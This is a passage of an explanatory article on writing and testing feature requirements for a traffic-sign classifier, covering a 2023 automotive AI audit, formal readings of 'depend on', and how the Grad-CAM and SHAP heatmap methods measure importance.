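# Turning a requirement on visual features into an explainability test for a neural network

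## The requirement and the audit that tested it

A traffic-sign classifier is a program that identifies the type of road sign in a small photograph, such as a 50 km/h limit or a warning of wild animals. In many cars, it feeds the display that reminds the driver of the current limit. The program is typically a deep neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetical operations with millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers give the network thousands of photographs with the correct answers, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers until the outputs mostly match, so nobody writes down the rule the network uses to tell signs apart. For each new image, the network computes a score for every type of sign, or class, and chooses the class with the highest score.

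Training of this kind favours correct answers regardless of which features produce them. Suppose nearly all the training photographs of the wild-animals sign have trees in the background. A network that responds to dark green in the corners of the image will do well on that class even if the leaping deer has no effect on its output. Researchers call a rule like this a shortcut. It works on the available images but fails when the coincidence no longer holds, for example when the same sign stands in front of a concrete wall.

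Accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly, is a poor way to detect shortcuts. Engineers measure it on images kept out of training, but those images normally come from the same collection, so they contain the trees too.

A system requirement can forbid the shortcut. For example, it can require the classifier to decide by the sign's shape (its outline), colour and symbol (the pictogram, digits or text), and not by the background, meaning every pixel outside the sign. This is a feature requirement, a functional requirement that specifies which visual features a model's decision must, may or must not depend on. Such a requirement is easier to write than to check, because a trained network contains no line of code about shape or colour that an inspector could read. In an explainability test, the tester tries to check it by applying an explanation method, which reports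 what the network's decision rested on, and comparing the result with the requirement.

*Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) reports an explainability test of this kind, which a traffic-sign classifier passed. The eight authors came from the car supplier ZF, the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company that specialises in IT security. The paper describes the test in barely more than a paragraph, but it is a good place to start because it goes from a general requirement to a verdict and is simple enough that its gaps are easy to spot.

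### Fifty requirements and one small system

The audit came out of AIMobilityAuditPrep, a project funded by BSI, which published the final report as *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022). The project started from a gap in the rules. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, and UN Regulation 155, which covers their cybersecurity, address conventional software and contain nothing specific to neural networks. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (2022), a white paper from BSI, the association of German testing companies and the research institute Fraunhofer HHI, also described many AI audit methods as still a subject of research and not yet practical.

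The project team selected whatever could apply to a neural network from the existing safety and security standards, and reworded or supplemented it to produce a catalogue of 50 generic requirements. These cover performance, robustness, explainability, external monitoring and documentation. Some apply to the whole vehicle system and some only to the AI component inside it. The team left fairness and privacy for later work.

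ISO 26262 sorts vehicle functions into four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A (lowest risk) to D (highest), according to how often people are exposed to the hazard, how well the driver can control it and how severe the injuries could be. The standard grades how strongly it recommends each method at each level, and Alagarswamy and colleagues graded their own requirements on the same scale.

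To test the catalogue in practice, they needed a system to audit. They compared ten driving functions, including collision avoidance, lane keeping and driver monitoring, and ruled out seven because attacks on the AI component were unrealistic or very hard, or because the function needed large models for which few suitable datasets exist. From the remaining three, they chose the traffic sign assistant over lane keeping and road user detection. They said they chose it because it was the simplest and least safety-relevant of the three, and they wanted to try more requirements with the resources they had. An assistant that only displays signs has no control over the car, but they assumed it might reach ASIL A if its output also went to a function that regulates speed.

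In a real assistant, a detector first finds the signs in the camera picture and cuts them out, and a classifier then determines the type of each. The audit covered only the classifier. The authors trained it on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public collection of photographs in 43 classes. The images are cropped from video recorded from a moving car, so the sign fills most of the frame and sits near the middle, with a narrow margin of background. Many of the images show the same physical sign, moments apart, as the car approached. The close cropping and the repeated signs both affect how much the audit's results can prove.

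The network was a ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer design that the authors chose as a sensible baseline for almost any image task. They trained it without augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of the training images (darker, blurred, tilted) so that such changes affect the network less. *Towards Secure AI Systems* (von Twickel, 2023), a set of conference slides by one of the authors, puts the system's standard accuracy above 99%, so the usual measure showed no problem.

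### Requirement 33

Requirement 33 in the catalogue begins "The model's decisions shall be explained", and its purpose is "to aid the comparison between the modelling of the system and the trained model".

In conventional car software, engineers often build a design model first, an executable description of what the function should do, and then produce the code from it. They can check the code by running both on the same inputs and looking for differences. Von Twickel lists this back-to-back comparison among the ISO 26262 methods behind the project's requirements for AI components. A trained network is also called a model, but it has no design model to compare it with. Alagarswamy and colleagues adapted the idea. Someone states how the network should reach its decision, an explanation method partly shows how it does, and the auditor compares the two.

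Before the audit, the authors rated every requirement for how hard it is to apply, how much work it takes to make it concrete for a particular use, and how testable it is. They also sorted the test procedures into metric-based ones, where a technical test yields a measurement, and evidence-based ones, where the auditor inspects documents, code or data. They then tried out three requirements, all of which carry the top grade, "highly recommended", at every ASIL. The table compares their ratings with what happened in the audit.

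| | Requirement 7 | Requirement 30 | Requirement 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Performance in the worst case | Independence of training, test and evaluation data | Explanation of decisions |
| Applicability | Complex | Simple | Complex |
| Work to make it concrete | Major | Minor | Minor |
| Testability | High | High | Medium |
| Planned type of procedure | Metric-based | Evidence-based | Both |
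| Number to reach | Accuracy above 90% | None | None |
| Verdict | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The auditors took each requirement through the same three steps. They first filled in whatever the requirement left unspecified and justified their choices, with help from domain experts where necessary. They then described the procedure. Finally, they assessed the outcome and gave a pass or fail verdict.

For Requirement 33, the first step meant choosing an explanation method and writing down the "modelling", the account of how the network should decide. This account was written as a feature requirement. Under it, the model's decision on a traffic sign image "shall depend on the figure displayed by the traffic sign", meaning its symbol, and on "the signs coloration and/or the shape of the sign". Von Twickel's slides combine colour and shape as "coloration/shape". Both versions contain "and/or", so on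 an ordinary reading a network that used only one of the three features would comply.

They chose Grad-CAM as the explanation method, which estimates how strongly each region of an image contributed to the score of a class. It produces a heatmap, a coloured overlay that shows the most influential regions in red. They applied it to 60 randomly chosen images from each of the 43 GTSRB classes, for a total of 2,580 heatmaps. They found that the most important information for the decision lay at the centre of the image. They analysed all 60 heatmaps for each class, reported that the results were similar throughout, and declared the requirement fulfilled.

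Getting from this finding to this verdict takes an extra inference, because the requirement concerns a sign's symbol, colour and shape, while the finding concerns a position in the frame. GTSRB images are cropped so that the sign is in the middle, which means that importance in the middle is roughly importance on the sign. That inference is fair, and it counts against cruder shortcuts, such as a network that responds to trees in the corners. But the cropping also makes the test easy to pass, because it leaves so little background that most networks with high accuracy on these images would be expected to produce a centred heatmap.

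A red centre also does not show which feature of the sign mattered. The two heatmaps printed in the paper come from classes 0 and 2, the 20 and 50 km/h limits. Both signs are white discs with a red rim, and only the digits differ. The digits are in the middle, while the rim and outline are nearer the edge of the crop, so if these heatmaps favour any of the three features, it is the symbol. That is enough for a pass because the requirement says "and/or". If it had also required shape and colour to contribute, the same heatmaps could have been grounds for a fail.

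### A requirement with a number

The same audit tested Requirement 7 on the same kind of classifier, but this test ran differently because the authors had set a number. The requirement is worded as generally as Requirement 33: "The performance shall be compliant to the allowed worst-case error." The authors measured performance as accuracy, took heavy rain as their example of a worst case, and required an accuracy above 90%. Their justification was weak. They said that heavy rain is common in Germany and that the assistant would still be reliable enough at 90%.

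They then used an image-processing library to add simulated heavy rain to GTSRB images and ran the classifier on the result. Von Twickel reports that the network classified 2,031 of the 2,580 images correctly, an accuracy of 78.72%. It needed 2,323 correct answers to pass, so it failed.

Alagarswamy and colleagues repeated the exercise with an adversarial attack in place of the rain. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters the pixels in small steps, each chosen to push the network towards error, while keeping the total change within a set limit. Accuracy fell to 21.40%, or 552 images, and the network failed again. They added that an attacker outside the laboratory would more likely tamper with the physical sign, so tests against physical attacks matter more.

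The 90% figure was also only an example. According to the paper, a real audit would need domain experts to justify it and to judge whether the simulated drops resemble real rain. But unlike Requirement 33, the test has specific values, so a reader who finds 90% too lenient or the rain too heavy can dispute them and rerun the test with others. Two auditors with the same images and the same network would reach the same verdict.

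The network apparently relied on the right part of the image, yet more than a fifth of its answers became wrong when the image showed rain. These results are compatible, because a network can rely on the digits and still misread them through streaks of water. It can also come to rely on the streaks. Heatmaps of the 549 failures might have helped to distinguish these cases, but the paper includes none. Its explainability test covered only ordinary images.

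Requirement 30, the third one they tried, requires the training, test and evaluation datasets to be independent of each other. The auditors inspected the source code, saw that it divides the data into three disjoint sets, judged that the sets follow the same distribution, and passed the system. They rightly warn that frames from a single video recording should never end up in different sets. This is especially important in GTSRB, where one physical sign supplies many frames, but the paper does not state whether the split kept all frames of a sign together. If it did not, part of the accuracy above 99% comes from test images that are near-copies of training images, backgrounds included. Even a clean split, which guards against an inflated accuracy figure, does not solve the shortcut problem, because test data from the same distribution contain the same coincidences. Only a requirement like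 Requirement 33 addresses the reasons for the network's answers.

### What the published account leaves open

Someone who wanted to repeat the test of Requirement 33 on another network would have to invent a good part of it. The published account lacks the following:

- A numerical pass mark, meaning a value, fixed before the test, that a measured quantity must reach. The auditors measured no such quantity in the first place. Their own catalogue classes Requirement 33 as both metric-based and evidence-based, but the audit contains only the inspection.
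- A rule for judging the heatmaps. The paper does not state how many people looked at the 2,580 images, whether they worked independently, or what they would have counted as a violation. One heatmap with a red patch in the corner might have sunk the verdict, or fifty might have been tolerable.
- Any separation of symbol, colour and shape. The requirement lists three features, and the result assigns importance to none of them.
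- A comparison model. Had the authors trained a second network to rely on the background on purpose, and had its heatmaps looked clearly different, the pass would carry more weight. As it is, nobody can tell whether this procedure would have caught an offender. (In their summary the authors mention two example networks. They describe only one, and they report a single set of explanations.)

The authors saw at least part of this. They remark that in real applications, depending on the modelling, one could build an automatic test to detect whether a certain amount of background information enters the decision. Such a test would need a record of which pixels belong to the sign and a limit on how much of the total importance may fall outside it, neither of which the audit had.

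The gaps should not count too heavily against Alagarswamy and colleagues, who call their feature requirement "exemplary" and the use case "schematic". They set out to show that an auditor can apply a generic catalogue to a concrete system at all. They showed this convincingly for Requirement 7, but for Requirement 33 they showed only that an auditor can fill in each of the three steps. The pass should therefore not be treated as evidence that this network, let alone a commercial one, bases its decisions on the features of the sign.

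### The follow-up project and the guideline

The authors next planned to try all 50 requirements, audit a more realistic system than a lone classifier, move some tests from simulation to actual hardware, and write a formal technical guideline. This was the purpose of a second project, AIMobilityAudit, with the same three partners. According to the trade news site B2B Cyber Security, it was to run until September 2024 and produce concrete test criteria that could later enter the safety checks for cars. Von Twickel, who presented the work in June 2023 while the project was running, also listed tests on industry-grade systems and a guideline for homologation, the official approval of a vehicle type.

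No results appear to have been published under the name AIMobilityAudit as of October 2026. BSI's web page *Automated driving as an AI application area* links to the preparatory project's reports and test software documentation and describes that project's results as a first step towards a technical guideline, but it lists nothing from the successor project.

It is less clear whether the guideline itself exists. GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles*, a catalogue page for the United Nations working party's January 2025 session in Geneva, lists two BSI papers under the agenda item on AI in vehicles. One is *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025), and the other has the same title preceded by "BSI Technical Guideline". The title fits the aims of AIMobilityAudit, and the date fits a project that was due to end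 four months earlier, but the catalogue does not connect the papers with the project. The title also refers to security requirements, which need not include tests of what a decision depends on.

A May 2025 version of BSI's English list of published guidelines, *Technical Guidelines*, had no entry on AI in vehicles. BSI describes even its published guidelines as recommendations that become binding only when a user specifies them for a particular case.

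BSI has since turned to AI audits in general. The consultancy usd's *A5* (2026) reported in July that the agency had released a German-only draft of an "AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture" and was accepting comments until the end of August. The draft is for all kinds of AI systems, so a carmaker assessing a sign classifier would still have to write its own feature requirement and the test for it.

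## What "depend on" can mean, and how to model the sign

A carmaker writing its own feature requirement could start from the audit's requirement that the decision depend on the sign's symbol, colour and/or shape. But "depend on" has at least four readings, and the same network can pass under one and fail under another, so the tester has to pick a reading before picking an explanation method.

Requirements for trained components are often vague. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Methods to Write Requirements for Machine Learning Components* (2023), a paper on autonomous vehicles, attributes this to engineers seldom knowing in advance what a trained component will output. Traffic signs are easier than most cases because regulations fix what each sign looks like, so the tester can write down beforehand what distinguishes one sign from another.

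### Four readings

We model an image as four parts: the sign's shape *s*, its colour *c*, its symbol *p* and the background *b*. The network's scores for all the classes are *z*(*s*, *c*, *p*, *b*), and the class it predicts is *f*(*s*, *c*, *p*, *b*). A prime marks a replacement, so *b*′ is some other background, and ∅ is a blank one, such as plain grey.

| Reading | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
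| Exclusion | The decision uses nothing but the sign, so a new background changes none of the scores | *z*(*s*, *c*, *p*, *b*′) = *z*(*s*, *c*, *p*, *b*) for every *b*′ |
| Sufficiency | The sign alone is enough to produce the same class | *f*(*s*, *c*, *p*, ∅) = *f*(*s*, *c*, *p*, *b*) |
| Necessity | For each of the three sign features, some change to that feature alone changes the class | *f*(*s*′, *c*, *p*, *b*), *f*(*s*, *c*′, *p*, *b*) and *f*(*s*, *c*, *p*′, *b*) each differ from *f*(*s*, *c*, *p*, *b*) for some *s*′, *c*′, *p*′ |
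| At least one | Some change to the sign as a whole changes the class | *f*(*s*′, *c*′, *p*′, *b*) ≠ *f*(*s*, *c*, *p*, *b*) for some *s*′, *c*′, *p*′ |

Each formula describes one image, and a requirement would apply it to all images of a class or of the whole collection.

Exclusion and sufficiency are easy to confuse. Under sufficiency, the background may change the scores as long as the sign by itself still produces the same winning class. Exclusion doesn't allow the background to change the scores at all. The two differ only because exclusion concerns the scores. If it concerned only the winning class, a tester who tried every possible background would find that the same networks pass under both readings.

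Necessity requires that *some* change to the feature affects the answer, because many changes should not. Replacing the digits 50 with 20 should change the answer, but replacing them with a 50 in a slightly different typeface should not. A usable requirement therefore lists the permitted replacements.

The "at least one" reading is the natural sense of "and/or". Its formula changes all three features together because a network may use two of them as backups for each other. If either the octagon or the letters are enough for the answer "stop", a tester who altered only one at a time would see no effect and wrongly conclude that the network uses neither.

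The split into four parts is a simplification. It leaves out lighting, blur, dirt and scratches, which all affect the sign's pixels. The parts are also not fully independent, since the outline is visible only where the sign's colour meets the background. The formulas are still useful because people who disagree about the requirement's wording can instead discuss which images to compare.

### Association and intervention

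All four formulas compare the network's output on an image with its output on an altered copy. They describe an intervention, in which the tester sets a feature to a chosen value, holds the rest fixed and records the output. Association is weaker evidence, which only shows which features accompany which answers in the available images.

Causal inference has separate notation for the two. P(stop | octagon) is the share of octagonal signs that the network labels "stop". P(stop | do(octagon)) is the share it would label "stop" if the tester gave octagonal outlines to signs of all kinds. In GTSRB, the image collection behind the audit, every octagon carries the word STOP, so the first quantity is close to 1 for a network that responds only to the letters. But if the tester puts an octagonal outline around a 50 km/h limit and leaves the digits alone, this network never labels the sign "stop",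 so the second quantity is 0 over such images. For a network that responds only to the outline, both quantities are 1. The tester cannot distinguish these two networks using unedited photographs, however many they collect.

*Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2022), a survey of explanation methods for image networks, makes the same distinction. It classes Grad-CAM, the method used in the audit, as "observed correlation", because Grad-CAM highlights features that go with a decision the network has already made, without anyone altering the image. Its example is a network that recognises a spoonbill, a pink wading bird. The heatmap covers the bird's body and head, but flamingos have the same body shape and colour, so these features cannot be what makes the bird a spoonbill.

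They also explain why researchers often settle for association. The full set of possible interventions can be long, complex and impractical. Even after an intervention, it can be hard to tell whether the effect came from the intended change or from something else that changed with it. For traffic signs, the second problem seems more serious. Rerunning a classifier on an altered image takes little compute, but a crude edit can leave marks that themselves affect the output.

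### A feature table for the signs

The readings of "depend on" treat shape, colour and symbol the same way, but these features play different roles in the signs. Whether a feature can matter depends on which classes the network has to tell apart.

The theoretical paper *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) makes this precise by distinguishing two kinds of question. "Why P rather than Q?" asks why the algorithm gave one output and not another that the questioner expected. "Why P but Q?" compares two real cases, such as two images that received different answers. The paper builds on the philosopher Peter Lipton's principle that a good answer to such a question cites a difference between the two cases and leaves out what they share. For a 50 km/h sign, the red rim can be part of the answer to "Why 50?" but not to "Why 50 rather than 20?", because both signs have one.

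A feature table collects these differences for the whole task by listing the shape, colour and symbol that define each class. The table below covers eight of the 43 GTSRB classes. Its last column names any feature that a correct classifier must use if it relies only on the sign, because another of the 43 classes differs in that feature alone.

| Class | Shape | Colour | Symbol | Cannot be ignored |
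|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h limit | Disc | White, red rim | Digits 20 | Symbol |
| 50 km/h limit | Disc | White, red rim | Digits 50 | Symbol |
| No vehicles | Disc | White, red rim | None | Symbol (its absence), shape |
| Yield | Triangle, point down | White, red rim | None | Shape |
| Wild animals | Triangle, point up | White, red rim | Leaping deer | Symbol |
| Stop | Octagon | Red, white edge | Letters STOP | No single feature |
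| No entry | Disc | Red, white edge | White bar | No single feature |
| Priority road | Square on its point | Yellow, white edge | None | No single feature |

Two speed limit signs differ only in their digits, so colour and shape cannot separate them. Yield and "no vehicles" signs differ only in shape. Either the octagon or the letters are enough to identify a stop sign, so a correct network could use one and ignore the other.

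Most of the 43 classes share their shape and colour with other classes. There are 15 warning triangles, 12 white discs with a red rim, eight blue discs, and four pale discs with dark diagonal strokes that mark the end of an earlier restriction. Only stop, yield, priority road and no entry have a combination of shape and colour that no other class shares. The other 39 classes cannot be identified without the symbol.

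If a test has established exclusion and the network also has high accuracy on every class, the network must be using something on the face of the sign, probably the symbol, to tell apart the 39 classes that share a shape and colour. The tester can conclude this without a heatmap. The argument can fail in GTSRB, where one physical sign supplies many frames, because a network could recognise an individual sign by a scratch or a sticker. To rule this out, the tester has to measure accuracy on physical signs that were not in the training data.

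No two of the 43 classes differ in colour alone, provided the diagonal strokes count as part of the symbol. A network that ignored colour could therefore still classify every clear image correctly, and a requirement that made colour necessary would fail it for no good reason. The audit's "and/or" is about right for colour, but it is too loose for speed limits, which can be told apart only by the symbol.

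### The stop sign under each reading

The readings of "depend on" differ most clearly for the stop sign, because its three features are redundant. Six imaginary networks all correctly label an ordinary photograph of a stop sign at a junction, but they differ in what produces the answer "stop".

| What produces the answer "stop" | Exclusion | Sufficiency | Necessity | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
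| The outline only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| The outline or the letters, either being enough | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| The outline, the colour and the letters, all required | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The outline, while the junction adds to the score | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| The outline and the junction, both required | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| The junction only | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

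The outline-only network passes exclusion and sufficiency, since changing the background doesn't change its output. It also passes "at least one", because replacing the octagon with a round sign would change its output. It fails necessity, because its output would still be "stop" if a tester repainted the sign blue or erased the letters.

Whether that failure should count against the network is debatable. A driver can still recognize a stop sign by its octagonal outline when it is covered in snow or seen from behind, so a network that responds to the outline has some merit. The only network in the table that passes necessity needs all three features, so faded paint or graffiti over the letters could make it miss the sign. That makes it the most fragile of the networks that ignore the background, and requiring necessity in every case would reward this fragility. A better rule is to require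 necessity only for features that the feature table lists as necessary. These include the symbol on speed limit signs, but no single feature of the stop sign.

"At least one" has the opposite weakness, because it passes a network that recognises stop signs only at junctions and would miss one at the exit of a car park. A requirement that lists what the decision shall depend on, as the audit's did, does not forbid dependence on anything else. If the engineers want to exclude the background, they have to say so separately.

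### A published case

A real network may have behaved much like the outline-only one. AlRegib and Prabhushankar examined a classifier trained on CURE-TSR, a traffic-sign dataset with 14 classes. They gave it an image of a no-turn sign and asked why it chose that class rather than "stop".

To answer, they used a method from *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020). The method keeps the image unchanged and computes a loss, a number that measures the mismatch between the predicted class and the class named in the question. It uses this loss to work out how the network would have to change to give the other answer. It then uses the result to weight the network's internal feature maps and combines them into a heatmap.

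The heatmap highlighted the lower left corner of the image, whereas most people would answer that the letters STOP are missing. AlRegib and Prabhushankar traced this to the dataset, in which the stop sign is the only class with its shape (they call it hexagonal, though it has eight sides). They concluded that the network had learned to detect a straight edge at the lower left, and that the missing edge counted against "stop".

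This conclusion is plausible, but it rests on one heatmap of one image, and no edit to the image confirmed it. A direct test would have been to give the no-turn sign a straight edge in that corner and see whether the score for "stop" goes up, or to erase the letters from a stop sign and see whether the score goes down. There was also little independent evidence for the method at the time. The only evaluation listed in the survey's overview is people looking at examples, and according to the survey, no metrics existed for contrastive explanations.

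If the conclusion is right, the network used a sign feature, so it would pass an "at least one" test. But one edge is only part of an octagon, and a priority-road sign, a square standing on its point, also has a slanting straight edge at the lower left. A rule that works among the 14 classes of CURE-TSR might therefore fail among the 43 of GTSRB. When the feature table gives the shape as "octagon", the requirement should state whether the whole outline has to matter or any part is enough.

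The explanation also depends on which class the image is compared with. When Prabhushankar and colleagues compared a no-right-turn sign with a similar class, the heatmap highlighted the missing lower part of the arrow, which belongs to the symbol. For a photograph of a bullmastiff, most of the 999 possible comparisons gave the same answer, the dog's face, because it distinguishes the dog equally well from a golf ball and a minibus. A tester who wants to know whether the digits matter should therefore compare a 50 sign with a 20 sign rather than with a stop sign.

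### Writing the requirement in a fixed form

Requirements engineers commonly avoid ambiguity by writing requirements in a fixed template with a fixed vocabulary. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo et al., 2025) adapts this approach to neural networks with the template "If *precondition*, then the LC shall *postcondition*", where LC stands for learned component. The precondition describes what is in the image, and the postcondition restricts the output.

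Authors may write both halves using only terms from a predefined glossary. Each term is a feature that is either present or absent, and authors combine terms with "and", "or" and "not". Some shorthand keeps the sentences readable. When terms exclude each other, naming one rules out the others, so "black hair" also means "not blond hair". When features have an order, a phrase such as "within 10 meters" covers all the shorter distance bands in the glossary.

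They wrote 23 requirements in this form. One bars a network that steers a simulated car from accelerating when another vehicle is in the same lane and no more than 10 metres ahead. It is based on a Virginia law against following too closely, but they deliberately made it weaker: it applies only at distances that are clearly too short, and it forbids acceleration but doesn't require braking. Any breach of the requirement therefore breaks the law, although a network can meet the requirement and still drive illegally. Another requires a network to give an image one of the 59 labels for kinds of bird if the image shows a single real animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs.

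The same approach works for signs. The feature table already contains the glossary terms for the sign, and the tester adds terms for backgrounds. A typical requirement would be that if the sign is a white disc with a red rim and the digits 50, and trees are behind it, then the classifier shall label it as a 50 km/h limit.

But a single statement of this kind does not express dependence. A network that labelled every image as a 50 km/h limit would satisfy it. Dependence appears only when several statements stand side by side:

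- For exclusion, the sign terms stay fixed, the background terms run through trees, sky, wall and street, and the required label stays the same. This covers the class but not the scores, since comparing scores involves two runs of the network and each statement covers only one. Mozumder and colleagues' six requirements about eyeglasses follow the same pattern. The network must detect the glasses whether the wearer is bald, has wavy hair or wears a hat.
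- For necessity of the symbol, the background, shape and colour stay fixed, the digits change from 50 to 20, and the required label changes with them.

The second pattern works for speed limits because the altered sign is another real sign with a correct label. But an octagon with the digits 50 is not a real sign, and the feature table has no row for it. The author of the requirement would have to decide what the network should do with such an image, perhaps "shall not label as a 50 km/h limit", and defend that choice. This is another reason to demand necessity only between classes that differ in a single feature.

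Someone also has to establish which terms are true of each image. Mozumder and colleagues used measurements of pen strokes for handwritten digits, a graph of vehicles and lanes for the driving scenes, and, for faces and animals, a second AI model that answered questions such as whether the object has feathers. They needed these labels to generate new test images, which a later section covers. In GTSRB, each image comes with its class, and the feature table gives the shape, colour and symbol for that class. But GTSRB has no background labels, so the tester would have to add them.

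### Can engineers specify what a network should look for?

*Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) makes a general argument that counts against this whole exercise. Safety standards call for engineers to break a broad requirement into detailed ones until the detail is enough to write the code. The paper argues that this is generally impossible for tasks given to neural networks, because if engineers could break the task down, they could program the pieces and would not need a network.

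The argument is sound for detailed requirements in that strict sense. The feature table does not specify how to find an octagon in a grid of pixels under changing light, which the network has to learn. But a test, unlike a program, needs only a description of the features that should matter and images that vary them. For traffic signs, that description is available.

Aravantinos and Diehl similarly propose inserting a "domain coverage model" between the requirement and the dataset. It divides a broad term like "urban" into cases such as one-way streets and roundabouts, so that engineers can trace each image to the case it represents. Engineers could use a list of backgrounds for the exclusion test in the same way, for example to check whether the collection contains any wild-animals signs without trees.

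Other objects are harder to describe. The position paper *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* (Rahimi, 2019) uses the pedestrian as an example. A pedestrian detector learns the concept from whatever examples are in its training images, and nobody writes down a definition. Rahimi proposed that engineers specify such concepts explicitly and then use the specification to find gaps in the dataset and the trained model.

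Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues, including Rahimi, carried out the proposal for pedestrians in *A multi-level semantic web for hard-to-specify domain concept, Pedestrian* (2021). They collected words that people use in connection with pedestrians from a large corpus of digitised books, online dictionaries and databases of word associations, rather than asking experts for a definition. This gave 3,273 words, or 1,207 without duplicates. They scored each word by how closely its use resembles that of "pedestrian" in Wikipedia and in Google News, kept the top quarter for each source, and arranged the remaining words into a network of topics.

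One of the terms was "wheelchair". Most of the commonly used pedestrian datasets had no wheelchair users, so a detector trained on them had little chance to learn that a person in a wheelchair is a pedestrian. Barzamini and colleagues collected images of wheelchair users, added them to the training data and retrained a detector, which then detected pedestrians more accurately.

In *CADE*, Barzamini and Rahimi (2022) turned the comparison into a general procedure. It extracts features from texts about the concept and from the dataset, then lists those that appear in the texts but not in the dataset. They applied it to three driving datasets and found several weaknesses the datasets shared, though only about 75% of the topics it generated were relevant.

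For a feature requirement, this work covers half of what Rahimi proposed. Both follow-up papers compare the concept with the dataset. The wheelchair experiment measures the trained detector's accuracy, which does not show what the detector responds to, since it could learn to spot wheels. An explainability test has to compare the specified features with those the network uses, in both directions. A feature that the network uses but the specification lacks is a possible shortcut. Ignoring a specified feature may be harmless, as with the colour of traffic signs, or a serious fault, as with the digits on a speed limit sign.

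Comparing the collection with the feature table is still useful for signs. Octagons and letters always appear together in GTSRB, so a tester who makes the comparison would see that no number of ordinary photographs can show which of the two a network uses.

### Poles and supplementary plates

Someone could object that exclusion is too strict, since the surroundings of a sign carry useful information. Most signs stand on poles, which helps distinguish them from the round "100" stickers on the backs of coaches. A driver assistant that confuses the two will display the wrong limit. In Germany, a supplementary plate below a speed limit may restrict it to wet roads or to certain hours. The type of road also helps when the digits are too blurred to read. On a motorway, a limit of 120 is more likely than 20, and human drivers use this.

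Whether to relax the requirement depends partly on the component. For the audited classifier, neither cue is a good reason to do so. The detector has to tell signs from stickers, while the classifier only names the type of a sign already found. The plate does not change that type. A 50 km/h limit with a plate for wet roads is still a 50 km/h limit, and another part of the assistant has to work out whether it applies.

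The type of road is harder to dismiss, because it could improve accuracy on blurred images. But it helps most when the sign is the expected one. A low limit at motorway roadworks is unexpected, so the background would bias the network towards the wrong answer where a driver most needs the reminder. A carmaker could reasonably accept that trade-off for a display that only informs the driver and refuse it for a function that controls the speed.

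If the engineers allow such a cue, they have to add it to the feature table, with its own column and a note of whether the network's decision must or may depend on it. Exclusion then applies only to the rest of the background, which *b* now represents. If *q* is the permitted cue, such as the plate, the condition becomes *z*(*s*, *c*, *p*, *q*, *b*′) = *z*(*s*, *c*, *p*, *q*, *b*) for every *b*′. The engineers have to decide whether to allow the cue before the test. Otherwise, anyone who finds a heatmap with a red patch below the sign can declare afterwards that the pole was a legitimate cue, and the requirement can no longer fail.

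## Measuring importance with heatmaps

Once the engineers have decided which pixels count as background, a tester can measure exclusion by adding up the importance that a heatmap assigns to those pixels. The 2023 audit relied on visual inspection of its heatmaps instead. The sum is easy to compute, but it depends heavily on the method used to produce the heatmap, and two of the most widely used methods, Grad-CAM and SHAP, work very differently.

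### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network, the type used in the audit, passes a photograph through a series of layers. Each layer produces feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly a learned pattern occurs at each place in the image. Early maps are fine-grained and show simple patterns such as edges, while later ones are coarser and show more complex patterns such as whole digits. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer because its maps show the most complex patterns that still have a position in the image.

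The method has four steps:

1. Run the network on the image. Record the feature maps *A*ₖ of the last convolutional layer and the score *z* of the class to be explained.
2. For each map, work out how fast *z* would rise if the numbers in the map increased slightly. This rate is the gradient. Its average over the map's *N* cells is the map's weight: *α*ₖ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ ∂*z*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*).
3. At each cell *i*, multiply every map's value by the map's weight, add up the results and replace a negative total with zero: *H*(*i*) = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ(*i*)).
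4. Enlarge the grid *H* to the size of the image by interpolation and lay it over the image in colour.

In a ResNet-18, the audited design, the cell values computed in steps 2 and 3 add up exactly to the class score, apart from a constant, before negative totals are removed. This is because the network computes each class score by averaging every feature map over its cells and adding up the weighted averages.

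The cells of a heatmap are hard to match to pixels. A ResNet-18 halves the width and height of the image five times, which reduces a 224-pixel input to 7 by 7 cells, each standing for a square of 32 by 32 pixels. If a speed limit sign is 180 pixels across and its red rim takes up a tenth of that, the rim is about half a cell wide. The smooth blobs in a printed heatmap come from the interpolation in step 4 and add no detail to the 49 cell values. A cell's value also depends on more than its own square, because the earlier layers combine information from most of the crop. A hot cell in the middle can therefore reflect the digits alone, or the digits together with the trees around the sign.

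Replacing negative totals with zero can hide a violation of a feature requirement. Suppose one feature map responds to foliage, and foliage lowers the score for "50 km/h limit" because the training photographs of that sign came from towns. The cells over the trees then have negative totals, and the heatmap leaves them blank. Yet the network violates exclusion, which forbids the background from changing the scores in either direction. Selvaraju and colleagues describe a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients to highlight regions that lower a class's score. A tester checking exclusion should run both the standard heatmap and this variant.

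Selvaraju and colleagues point out that any output with a gradient can serve as the score in step 2, so a tester can use the difference between the scores for 50 and 20 instead of the score for a single class. The resulting heatmap highlights the image regions that raise the score for 50 relative to the score for 20.

### SHAP

SHAP measures importance by blanking out parts of the image and recording how the class score changes. It is based on the Shapley value, which cooperative game theory uses to divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. For an image, the players are regions, such as the squares of a grid, and the payoff is the class score.

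Let *v*(*S*) be the score when only the regions in the set *S* are visible and a baseline, such as plain black, replaces the others. With *M* regions in total, the value of region *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ over all *S* without *i* of [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

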